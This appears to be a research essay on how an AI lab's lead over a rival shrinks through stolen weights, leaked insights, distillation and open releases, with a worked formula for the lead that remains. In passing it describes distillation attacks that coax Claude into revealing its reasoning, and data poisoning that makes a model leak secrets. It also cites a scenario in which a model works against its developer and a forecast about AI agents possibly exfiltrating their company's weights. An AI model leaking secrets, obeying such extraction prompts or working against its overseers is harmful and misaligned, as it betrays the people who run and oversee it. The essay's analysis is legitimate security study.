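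The spying seems to have reduced East Germany's own research. The working paper estimates that an industry that received one standard deviation more stolen information later filed fewer patent applications, a drop of about half the average number. Meyersson concluded that spying is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader", in remarks quoted by OODA Loop, a security news site. Even so, the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return on spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year, while the foreign intelligence service's operating budget was only in the tens of millions of marks.

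### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, 2019) that stealing the plans of a modern weapon helps a rival much less than people assume. Weapons have become so complex that no document contains all the knowledge needed to build them. Much of it is in the experience of the engineers and companies that make them. Their two main cases are Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War and China's efforts to imitate American stealth fighters. Germany could build comparable battleships fairly quickly, but China has found stealth fighters much harder to match, despite extensive spying.

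The Soviet Union often struggled to use the technology it stole during the Cold War, and many acquisitions led to dead ends, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. East Germany had copied IBM's leading computer of the 1960s, but when it tried to make a one-megabit memory chip in the 1980s, spying could no longer make up for what its industry lacked.

The Soviets copied the atomic bomb, a very advanced weapon, at the first attempt. It still took them four years, even though they had excellent physicists and a government willing to commit almost any resources.

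### How stolen weights compare

The Soviets and East Germans mostly stole instructions for making things, whereas a weights file is the finished product. A thief can use it without the experience that went into making it, so the need for experience that Gilli and Gilli describe does little to protect the owner of a finished model. A stolen model is also quicker to check than the American data, which Kurchatov's team spent years verifying. Engineers can run the model on standard tests and see within days whether it performs as expected, although a hidden trigger would be harder to find.

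Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are the scarce material that the leader tries to keep from the thief. But the Soviets had to create an industry before they could build one bomb, whereas China already has enough chips to run a stolen model. A chip shortage would limit the number of copies, much as a plutonium shortage left the Soviet Union with five bombs, but it would not delay the first one by four years. Holloway's estimate implies that theft saved about a third of the lag, which is therefore probably too low for a rival that wants to use a stolen model as it is.

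Assadi expected spying to matter less if AI progress came mainly from making models larger, because there would be fewer important ideas to steal. That is reasonable for ideas, but stealing weights would matter more. The more a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, the more a thief saves by copying the weights.

The older cases are a better guide to what happens when the rival tries to build the next model, which takes more than the stolen weights. Gilli and Gilli's argument also applies to the chips, which are among the world's hardest products to manufacture. A rival that relied on stolen models might neglect its own research, as East Germany apparently did, and be left behind once the thefts stopped.

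A stolen AI model that can do research could let a rival catch up faster than earlier thieves did, because it could help work out the methods and software that the rival did not steal. Earlier thieves stole nothing that could help them in this way, so their slow progress is weak evidence about how quickly such a rival would catch up.

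## How a lead leaks without the weights being stolen

Soviet and East German spies mostly took know-how, and a rival can take an AI laboratory's know-how even if its weights are secure. The rival can also distill the laboratory's public models by training its own models on their answers. It can read published research and download open-weight models without breaking any rules. A laboratory that reached SL5 for its weights would still lose part of its lead in these ways.

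### Research secrets

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include new designs for models, better ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. They cite research showing that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. The computing power that developers spend on training frontier models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year. Together these make a 15-fold annual gain, and on a logarithmic scale the share that comes from algorithms is:

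log 3 ÷ (log 3 + log 5) ≈ 0.41

If insights and chips account for the same shares of the gap between two countries as they do of AI progress in general, a rival that obtained all of the leader's insights but no more chips would close about two fifths of the gap. This is probably an upper limit for China, because its laboratories find many of the same methods independently.

A stolen insight stays useful for longer than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A laboratory that had learned the method before its inventors published it could have improved every model it trained from then on, even without obtaining an existing model. It would have needed chips, data and good engineers, all of which the leading Chinese laboratories have, though they have fewer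 chips than they want.

Insights are harder to guard than weights because many of the best ones are short. The study's participants thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights also sit in code, documents, messages and slides, on many people's laptops and in their heads. The study lists 44 ways of stealing them, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are new:

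- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in conversation
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later gives secrets away

The twenty experts in the study judged several methods feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including using exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about spying through people and about staff who accidentally give things away at conferences or over drinks. These are the judgements of a small group, but they are consistent with the Ding case, in which an engineer needed only a note-taking app.

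Dean counts a theft of secrets as successful if the attacker gets one kilobyte (about 170 words) of the ten most valuable kilobytes that a laboratory produced in the past month. Stealing the weights in his scenario means moving about two terabytes a month. He says stealing the secrets is a million times smaller a task, but by his own figures it is two billion times smaller. If outgoing data were limited to 10 megabits per second, sending the two terabytes would take almost 19 days, and sending the kilobyte would take less than a thousandth of a second. Limiting outgoing data, the best defence for weights, is therefore useless for protecting insights, which an employee can memorise anyway.

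Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to such secrets in 2024. He assumed that 0.5% of them, or five people, were leaking to China, roughly the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. One wartime project is weak evidence for that rate, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, since one well-placed person would be enough. Even if the company limited access to 200 closely watched employees, Dean thought at least one spy or coerced person would probably remain among them.

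Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, matched to the same five grades of attacker as the security levels for weights. The main defence at every level above the lowest is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what their work requires. The first two levels are mostly good commercial practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and separate sections of the company network. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated and shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and communication.

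A laboratory can lock its weights in an enclave without limiting what staff discuss, but it can't protect insights unless it restricts those discussions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect the top security levels to hurt productivity more when applied to insights than when applied to weights. Internal AI tools also make compartments harder to maintain, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees material from projects they aren't supposed to know about.

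### Staff who change employers, and rivals who work it out

Researchers who change jobs take what they remember with them. So far these moves probably favour the US. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. But counting researchers is misleading, because even a kilobyte of information can matter. One researcher who returns to China could take a method that no Chinese laboratory has, while a researcher moving the other way often comes from a company that has already published its best ideas.

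Rivals can also come close to matching a leader's system without inside help. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories built similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. Competitors know where to put their effort once a company shows that something works, and security measures can't hide that from them when the product is on sale.

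Copying a method still takes time. Epoch AI notes that a rival that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would still have to do its own training run. That might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy what works.

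### How distillation works

A company that wants to distil a stronger model writes many thousands of prompts in an area where its own model is weak, such as coding. It sends them to the stronger model, throws away the bad answers, and trains its own model to predict the good ones word by word. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write the answers. Distillation originally referred only to training a small model to match a large one's probabilities for every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies can't do this with a rival's closed model, because the public interface doesn't reveal those probabilities.

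The most useful answers include the model's reasoning, which American companies now usually hide, but distillers try to get it anyway. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says a company can also use the stronger model to clean training data or to grade a weaker model's attempts as it learns by trial and error.

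Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so distillers go through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted |
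|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic found MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can thus start collecting a new model's outputs within a day of its release, though it still has to train its own model on them.

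### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and significantly shortens their development times and lowers their costs. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired this way.

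The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy. The scale of the effort is good evidence of how much the companies want the data, but not of how much it improves their models. Some of the advisory's details are also questionable. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

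The claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is the most disputed. When the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar claim in July, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Other accounts date Fable 5 to June, which would still have left Moonshot only weeks to use its data. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also said that evidence was lacking. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a company could add some data from a new model late in training, but it's hard to believe that Fable accounts for most of K3's ability.

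None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own strength, Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. China's commerce ministry also called the charge groundless, but added that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use themselves. It threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

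Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate when a company has permission, so that part of the reply doesn't address the accusation. The denial looks weak given a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that these documents show Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

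### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Distillation can work. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of R1, a model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. On hard science questions, it scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 33.8% on the science questions. Judging by the mathematics test alone, distillation reduced the computing power needed for the smaller models by a factor of a hundred or more. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the reduction over a broad range of skills is severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in computing power without closing it.

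If chips and algorithms together advance the frontier 15-fold a year, this guessed saving of threefold to fivefold equals about five to seven months of progress. Chinese models are about six months behind with the help of distillation, so without it they would be 11 to 13 months behind. On these figures, distillation closes roughly half of the gap.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, would consider that far too high. He estimates that the campaigns Anthropic reported yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them for MiniMax and Moonshot. That is enough to improve the later stages of a model's training, since his institute's Olmo 3 used a set of 20 billion tokens for one such stage. But he considers DeepSeek's share negligible, and doubts that distillation is crucial to the performance of any of the three companies' models.

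Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concludes that distillation is becoming less important, mainly because the best models now owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, a growing stage of training. In this stage, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. The attempts have to come from the model itself, so a company can't collect them from Claude. Distillation still helps most when a company enters a new field in which American models are far ahead. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also thinks Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without it.

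CNAS replies that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to put so much effort into something that didn't benefit them. It also admits that nobody can measure the effect directly, because that would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither CNAS nor Lambert is neutral, since CNAS wants the government to act against distillation and Lambert's institute uses it in its own work.

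Lambert has the better explanation of how the models get their abilities, but CNAS is right that the companies must be gaining something from the effort. A saving of one to four months seems more likely than half a year. The saving probably varies a lot between companies, and DeepSeek may gain very little.

### Publication and open-weight releases

A leader also gives away part of its lead by publishing research. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, which nearly all language models still use. American companies have become more secretive since then, and much of the open publishing now comes from China. DeepSeek, for example, has published methods that save computing power, and American laboratories read such papers too. Publishing therefore spreads knowledge in both directions between the US and China, and may currently help the leader.

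A country with enough chips but no frontier laboratory can download an open-weight model and run it. Epoch AI found that these models were four months behind the frontier in early 2026, a gap it compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An American lead over such a country in released models is therefore a matter of months, even if nobody steals anything.

Open release also spreads what one company has distilled. CNAS notes that once a Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, other Chinese developers can freely distil from the result. They may lose little by using the copy. Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to learn from because researchers can modify them. Now that models as large as Kimi K3 are openly available, blocking access to Claude and GPT does less than it would have two years ago.

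### Comparing the routes

The estimates of the share closed are rough, and the routes overlap, so one can't simply add them up.

| Route | Share of the gap it closes | Speed | How well the leader can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Nearly all, for a rival that uses the model as it is | Weeks, once the file is out | Well against criminals, badly against a state's top-priority operation |
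| Algorithmic insights | Up to about two fifths, with benefits for later models | Minutes to pass on, then perhaps three months of training | Badly, unless researchers accept strict limits on what they share |
| Distillation | A little to about half, mostly in skills the rival chooses | A day to start, then weeks or months of training | Partly for released models, completely for internal ones |
| Publication and open weights | Everything up to the level of the best open model | At once | Only by holding back its own releases |

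Stealing the weights is the only way to get the leader's complete newest model, including one it has never released. Distillers have to wait for a release, so measures against distillation don't protect the part of the lead that comes from unreleased models.

Toner (2026) told a Senate hearing in April that companies have had mixed success in stopping misuse of their released models, partly because they also want the models to be easy to use. Each company also sees only part of a distillation campaign that uses several providers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share it with Claude's developer. Distillers may also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct attacks.

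The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could spoil the data without alerting distillers, who might otherwise switch accounts, but it would also give worse answers to any innocent customers the company wrongly suspected. The surest way to prevent distillation through an API is to stop selling API access, but Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will give up that business soon.

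### Whether blocking one route pushes rivals to another

There is good evidence that rivals switch between targets. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation in 2026, Chinese developers rushed to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A crackdown by one or two companies protects those companies more than the American lead. A simultaneous block by every American company would have been a useful test, because analysts could have watched whether the Chinese lag grew.

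Rivals also switch between routes, and export controls on chips have made distillation more attractive. It lets a company that is short of chips benefit from somebody else's, and Lambert thinks getting round a ban on a model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. The documents that Reuters reviewed suggest that China uses distillation partly to offset the American controls.

It is less clear whether an effective block on distillation would lead to more theft of weights. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories, after which Chinese suppliers would produce the training data instead, an ordinary business response that wouldn't require espionage. A start-up can distil a model with a few engineers and a reseller, but it can't run an OC5 operation. An intelligence service that can run one has reason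 to steal weights whether or not distillation works.

A shift from weights to insights is easier to imagine, because the same spies can go after either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a laboratory might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. An intelligence service would probably then target that laboratory's researchers and their documents. The leader would still be better off than if its weights had been stolen, since the rival would have to train its own model with fewer chips.

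## Calculating an effective lead

A leader planning around its lead has to combine the chance of theft with how much a stolen copy would help the rival. A short formula can do this, but it only illustrates the argument. Neither the formula nor the numbers in the first example are published estimates.

Let *L* be the nominal lead in months, *p* the chance that the rival steals the weights, and *c* the conversion. Let *d* be the age of the stolen model once the rival has it running, meaning how many months it is behind the leader's newest model by then. A copy that is a month old can't by itself bring the rival closer than one month, so the most it can close is *L* − *d*. The rival closes a share *c* of that:

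lead after theft = *L* − *c* × (*L* − *d*)

expected lead = *L* − *p* × *c* × (*L* − *d*)

If the copy is so old that *d* is as large as *L*, the rival gains nothing on the leader by using it.

Suppose *L* is 8 months, *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.75 and *d* is 1 month. Eight months is at the top of the plausible range for released models, though Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A theft would close 0.75 × (8 − 1) = 5.25 months of the gap and leave the leader 2.75 months ahead. Averaged over theft and no theft, the lead is about 5.4 months.

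### Why the average misleads

The leader will have a lead of eight months if nobody steals the weights and 2.75 months if somebody does, never the average of 5.4 months. A plan that needs four months and one that needs six each have a 50% chance of having enough time, although judging by the average would make the first look safe, with more than a month to spare, and the second look impossible.

| Lead the plan needs | Is the average of 5.4 months enough? | Chance that the leader has enough |
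|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Yes | 100% |
| 4 months | Yes | 50% |
| 6 months | No | 50% |
| 9 months | No | 0% |

An average is useful when a good result can make up for a bad one. A company that earns a bit more for every month it is ahead can reasonably plan its revenue around the average of 5.4 months. But a laboratory that needs four months to test a dangerous model has to know the chance of keeping at least that much of its lead. If nobody steals the weights, it has four months to spare, but it can't use them to make up for the time it loses if somebody does. It will probably also carry out such a plan only once, so it can't rely on good and bad results averaging out.

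The leader can also decide how sure it wants to be and count only on the lead it would keep with that probability. A leader that wants to be 90% sure has an effective lead of 2.75 months if the chance of theft is above 10%, and eight months if it is below. Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 20% would not change that figure, even though it would raise the four-month plan's chance of success from 50% to 80%. For a particular plan, the chance of success is therefore a better measure than a single number of months.

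In reality, the lead after a theft could take many values, because nobody knows how old the stolen copy will be or how well the rival will use it. A plan's chance of success would then fall gradually, rather than in two steps, as the time it needed increased.

### How the chance of theft builds up

A chance of theft means little without a period of time. If the chance in any one month is *q*, and the months are independent, then:

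chance of at least one theft in *n* months = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A 5% monthly chance of theft becomes 26% over six months, 46% over a year and 71% over two years. The period that matters for a laboratory's plan runs until the plan is finished. If the laboratory intends to start a four-month slowdown a year from now, that period is 16 months, and the chance of theft is 56%. To keep the chance below 10% for one year, the laboratory would need a monthly chance below about 0.9%.

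The months may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the laboratory's defences always stop this attacker and a 50% chance that they fail in 10% of months. The chance of theft in the first month is still 5%, but over a year it is 36%, instead of the 46% for independent months, because each month without a theft is some evidence that the defences work. The monthly chance can also rise. A rival has more reason to try when the laboratory builds a model that can do AI research, and its hackers will have better AI tools by then.

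### Several routes at once

The same arithmetic applies to separate routes. If outside hackers have a 30% chance of getting the weights this year and a spy on the staff has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, provided the routes are independent. That chance would be 30% if the spy could succeed only when the hackers also did, and 50% if the two could never both succeed.

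Hackers and spies often work together. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China's hackers think they can steal the weights only with help from its spies. Treating hacking and spying as separate routes would then count one operation twice.

A rival can also steal from more than one company. If three American companies have models of similar quality and each independently has a 20% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is 49%. But the companies use many of the same chips, cloud services and software, so one flaw could expose all of them. This lowers the chance of at least one theft below 49% but raises the chance that the rival gets several models at once.

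The calculation is harder when different routes let a rival steal different things. Algorithmic insights might close 40% of the gap, and the rival would need perhaps three months to train a model with them. With *c* at 0.4 and *d* at 3, stealing only the insights would reduce an eight-month lead to six. If a rival stole both, the 75% closed by the weights and the 40% closed by the insights couldn't be added together, because the stolen model already embodies many of the insights. If the insights closed 40% of the gap remaining after the weights were stolen, the combined conversion would be 1 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.85, and the lead would fall to about two months.

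Suppose the chance of losing the weights is 50% and the chance of losing important new insights is 80%. For the second column of chances, we assume that anyone who gets the weights also gets the insights, as a well-placed spy might.

| What the rival steals | Lead left | Chance if the thefts are independent | Chance if a weight thief also gets the insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 10% | 20% |
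| Insights only | 6 months | 40% | 30% |
| Weights only | 2.75 months | 10% | 0% |
| Both | About 2 months | 40% | 50% |

The four-month plan has a 50% chance in both columns because the leader would still have enough time for it after losing the insights, but not after losing the weights. A seven-month plan has a 10% chance if the thefts are independent and a 20% chance if they are correlated. The calculation should include only new losses, since the nominal lead already reflects past leaks.

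### Winning the lead back

A lead that shrinks after a theft may grow again. Take Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory's advantage in chips could make its research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's. In one month, the rival covers ground that the leader covers in 1 ÷ 1.9 = 0.53 months. The lead therefore grows by the other 0.47 months. In general, if the leader is *s* times as fast:

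months of lead gained per month = 1 − 1 ÷ *s*

At 0.47 months a month, the 5.25 months lost in the example take about 11 months to regain.

| Leader's speed relative to the rival | Lead gained per month | Time to get back to 4 months | Time to get back to 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.17 months | 7.5 months | 32 months |
| 1.5 times | 0.33 months | 3.8 months | 16 months |
| 1.9 times | 0.47 months | 2.6 months | 11 months |
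| 3 times | 0.67 months | 1.9 months | 8 months |

A lead can't grow by more than a month per month, so even an enormously faster leader would need more than five months to regain the lead it lost, though it would get back to a four-month lead much sooner. At 1.9 times the rival's speed, a laboratory that discovered a theft could start its four-month plan less than three months late, if it was willing to work at full speed until then.

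A leader that works faster than its rival could also pause for longer than its lead suggests. The 2.75 months left after the theft are months of work at the leader's pace. If a rival works at about half that pace, it would need 5.2 months to catch up, so the lead could outlast a four-month pause despite the theft. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if the US slowed down, rather than how large it is today. A pause would also give Chinese laboratories less new work to copy.

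This calculation depends on the leader being 1.9 times as fast, and the record so far gives little support for that. At that speed, the American lead would have grown by about 17 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, but on Epoch AI's index it averaged seven months over that period. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, which is also much longer than the measured lead.

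Parrack's figure could still be right for the coming years if chips matter more once AI does the research. Even then, a thief may keep some of the benefit permanently. Epoch AI points out that catching up once makes it easier for a laboratory to leapfrog the leader later. Eleven months is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long recovery would take.

### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes a theft in detail, and the formula can be applied to it. In mid-2026, China's hackers believe they can steal the model weights of OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, but perhaps only once. Chinese leaders debate whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. They wait until February 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research.

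The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers that run Agent-2. They extract the encryption keys through a weakness in the hardware and copy about 4% of the weights from each server, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic. They have all the weights in under two hours. An AI system that monitors the network detects the unusual transfer, but too late.

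DeepCent, the Chinese project, then has to run Agent-2 on a mixture of chips, many of them worse than OpenBrain's and harder to program. Agent-2 is very good at this sort of engineering, and in a footnote *AI 2027* describes it bringing the Chinese data centres close to American efficiency within about a month. The copy was up to date when the thieves took it, so *d* is about 1.

According to Dean, China is about six months behind before the theft and two or three months behind afterwards. With *L* at 6 and *d* at 1, the conversion is (6 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.8 for a two-month lag and (6 − 3) ÷ 5 = 0.6 for a three-month lag, or about 0.7. However, in a later essay, AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, describes China as lagging by three to six months through 2028. The midpoint of that range, 4.5 months, would imply a conversion of only 0.3.

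The figure of 0.7 also combines the effect of the theft with the recovery that follows. The two-month lag is for August, five months after DeepCent got Agent-2 running well, and by then OpenBrain is working twice as fast as DeepCent. At twice its rival's speed, a leader gains half a month of lead per month, or 2.5 months in five. For China to be only two months behind in August, it must have been almost level in the spring, and something must have slowed OpenBrain's recovery. One possible explanation is that, in the scenario, a Chinese spy passes on OpenBrain's secrets until August. The conversion right after the theft was therefore probably closer to 1.

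*AI 2027* calls a second theft a toss-up but does not include one, for two main reasons. OpenBrain could quickly make another theft much harder by closing many of its data centres' fast internet connections. It would then take more than three months to steal its next model, Agent-3, which is a file of about 10 terabytes. China is also only two or three months behind, so it has less to gain from a much more expensive operation. If the delay *d* is at least three months and the lead *L* is no more than three, *L* − *d* is zero or less, and the copy would arrive too late to help China catch up.

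This argument depends on the estimate that copying the weights takes three months. Brown and colleagues have since found that thieves might shrink a weights file by a factor of 16 or more, which would cut the copying time to under a week. The copy would then be about a month old by the time it was running. At a conversion of 0.7, a second theft would reduce a three-month lead to 1.6 months. It is defensible to assume one theft in the story, but a planner should allow for two.

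The loss matters most in September 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against it. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. Others at the company reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. If OpenBrain still had a six-month lead, they would have to rely mainly on the claim that the evidence is inconclusive.

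### What a month is worth when AI progresses faster

In the scenario, a two-month lead over China in August 2027 is a larger gap in ability than the six-month lead before the theft. In late 2026, OpenBrain's AI doubles the pace of its algorithmic research. Algorithms account for half of normal progress, so overall progress is 1.5 times as fast as normal, and a six-month lead equals nine months of ordinary progress. By August 2027, the AI makes algorithmic research 25 times as fast and overall progress about 13 times as fast. A two-month lead then equals 26 months of ordinary progress, almost three times the earlier gap.

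Real progress has also sped up, though much less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

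METR also tracks time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

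| Lead | Leader's time horizon relative to the rival's, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

By this measure, a four-month lead today gives the leader about the same advantage as an eight-month lead did at the older pace. A theft that closes 5.25 months of the gap also takes away more of that advantage than it would have at the older pace.

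Very fast progress could make even a short lead decisive. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines that everyone can see that the US will reach superintelligence three months before China. China might feel it had to either give up or do something drastic, such as attacking American data centres, though the same fear could lead to a deal.

Faster AI progress makes each month of lead a bigger advantage over the rival, but it doesn't give a laboratory more time to work carefully. If a laboratory needs four months because people have to examine test results or governments have to negotiate, it will still need four months when its AI improves twice as fast, and may need more because there is more to check. AI that speeds up safety work could offset this, but only for work that doesn't have to wait for people. A plan to gain a military advantage could therefore succeed with a shorter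 lead, but a plan to slow down and be careful probably could not.

### When the leader doesn't notice the theft

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain notices the theft the same morning. In Dean's slightly less optimistic forecast, the US government finds out within a month. In both, the leader learns of the theft soon enough to change its plans.

A leader that doesn't notice the theft will still believe it is eight months ahead when it is 2.75 months ahead. Suppose it stops development for four months, and the rival keeps progressing at the pace the leader had before the pause. The rival overtakes it after 2.75 months and stays ahead for the last five weeks of the pause. Even then, the leader might not find out if the rival keeps its best model secret. If the leader had known about the theft, it could have chosen a shorter pause, rebuilt its lead before pausing, or tried to negotiate a joint pause with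 the rival.

Seeing no sign of a theft helps only as much as the leader's monitoring is good. If the chance of theft was 50% and the laboratory would have noticed 60% of thefts, there is still a 29% chance that the rival has the weights:

0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

The four-month plan would then have a 71% chance, which is better than 50% but far from certain.

An unnoticed thief can also keep copying new models, in which case *d* stays small and the lead never recovers.

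A leader can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly believe that a rival has its weights. It may then give up a plan that would have worked, or speed up to stay ahead of a competitor that is really eight months behind. Good detection lets the leader avoid both mistakes.

### Which inputs matter most

For the four-month plan, one can calculate how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the leader to keep a four-month lead even after a theft.

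| Input | Value in the example | Value needed to keep 4 months after a theft | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal lead, *L* | 8 months | 13 months | Measurements of released models; a guess for internal ones |
| Conversion, *c* | 0.75 | 0.57 | Reasoning about chips, and one scenario |
| Age of the copy, *d* | 1 month | 2.7 months | Copying times, plus a guess about getting the model to run |
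| Chance of theft, *p* | 50% | No value is enough | Mostly a guess |

The size of the nominal lead, which gets the most attention, has little effect on the lead after a theft. Each extra month of nominal lead adds only a quarter of a month to it, because the rival takes the other three quarters. A nominal lead of six months fits the evidence on released models better than eight, but using it only reduces the lead after a theft from 2.75 months to 2.25. The debate over whether China is six or nine months behind therefore matters mainly if nobody steals the weights.

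The age of the copy is more promising for the leader. Delaying the thief by less than two months would save the plan, and a strict limit on outgoing data might do that even if it couldn't prevent the theft. Reducing conversion by about a quarter would also be enough, but the leader has less control over conversion.

The chance of theft determines how likely the leader is to end up with a reduced lead, not how large that remaining lead is, so it matters most for plans that a theft would ruin. It is also the input with the least evidence. On *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm that OpenAI's own AI agents took any of the company's weights in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. This small group's forecast about one known incident is little help in estimating the chance of a secret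 theft by a state.

If the chance of theft could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the average lead in the example is between 3.8 and 7 months, and the four-month plan has a 20% to 80% chance of working. A leader that can't narrow that range doesn't know whether its plan is more likely to work or fail.

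## Whether security should come before plans that rely on a lead

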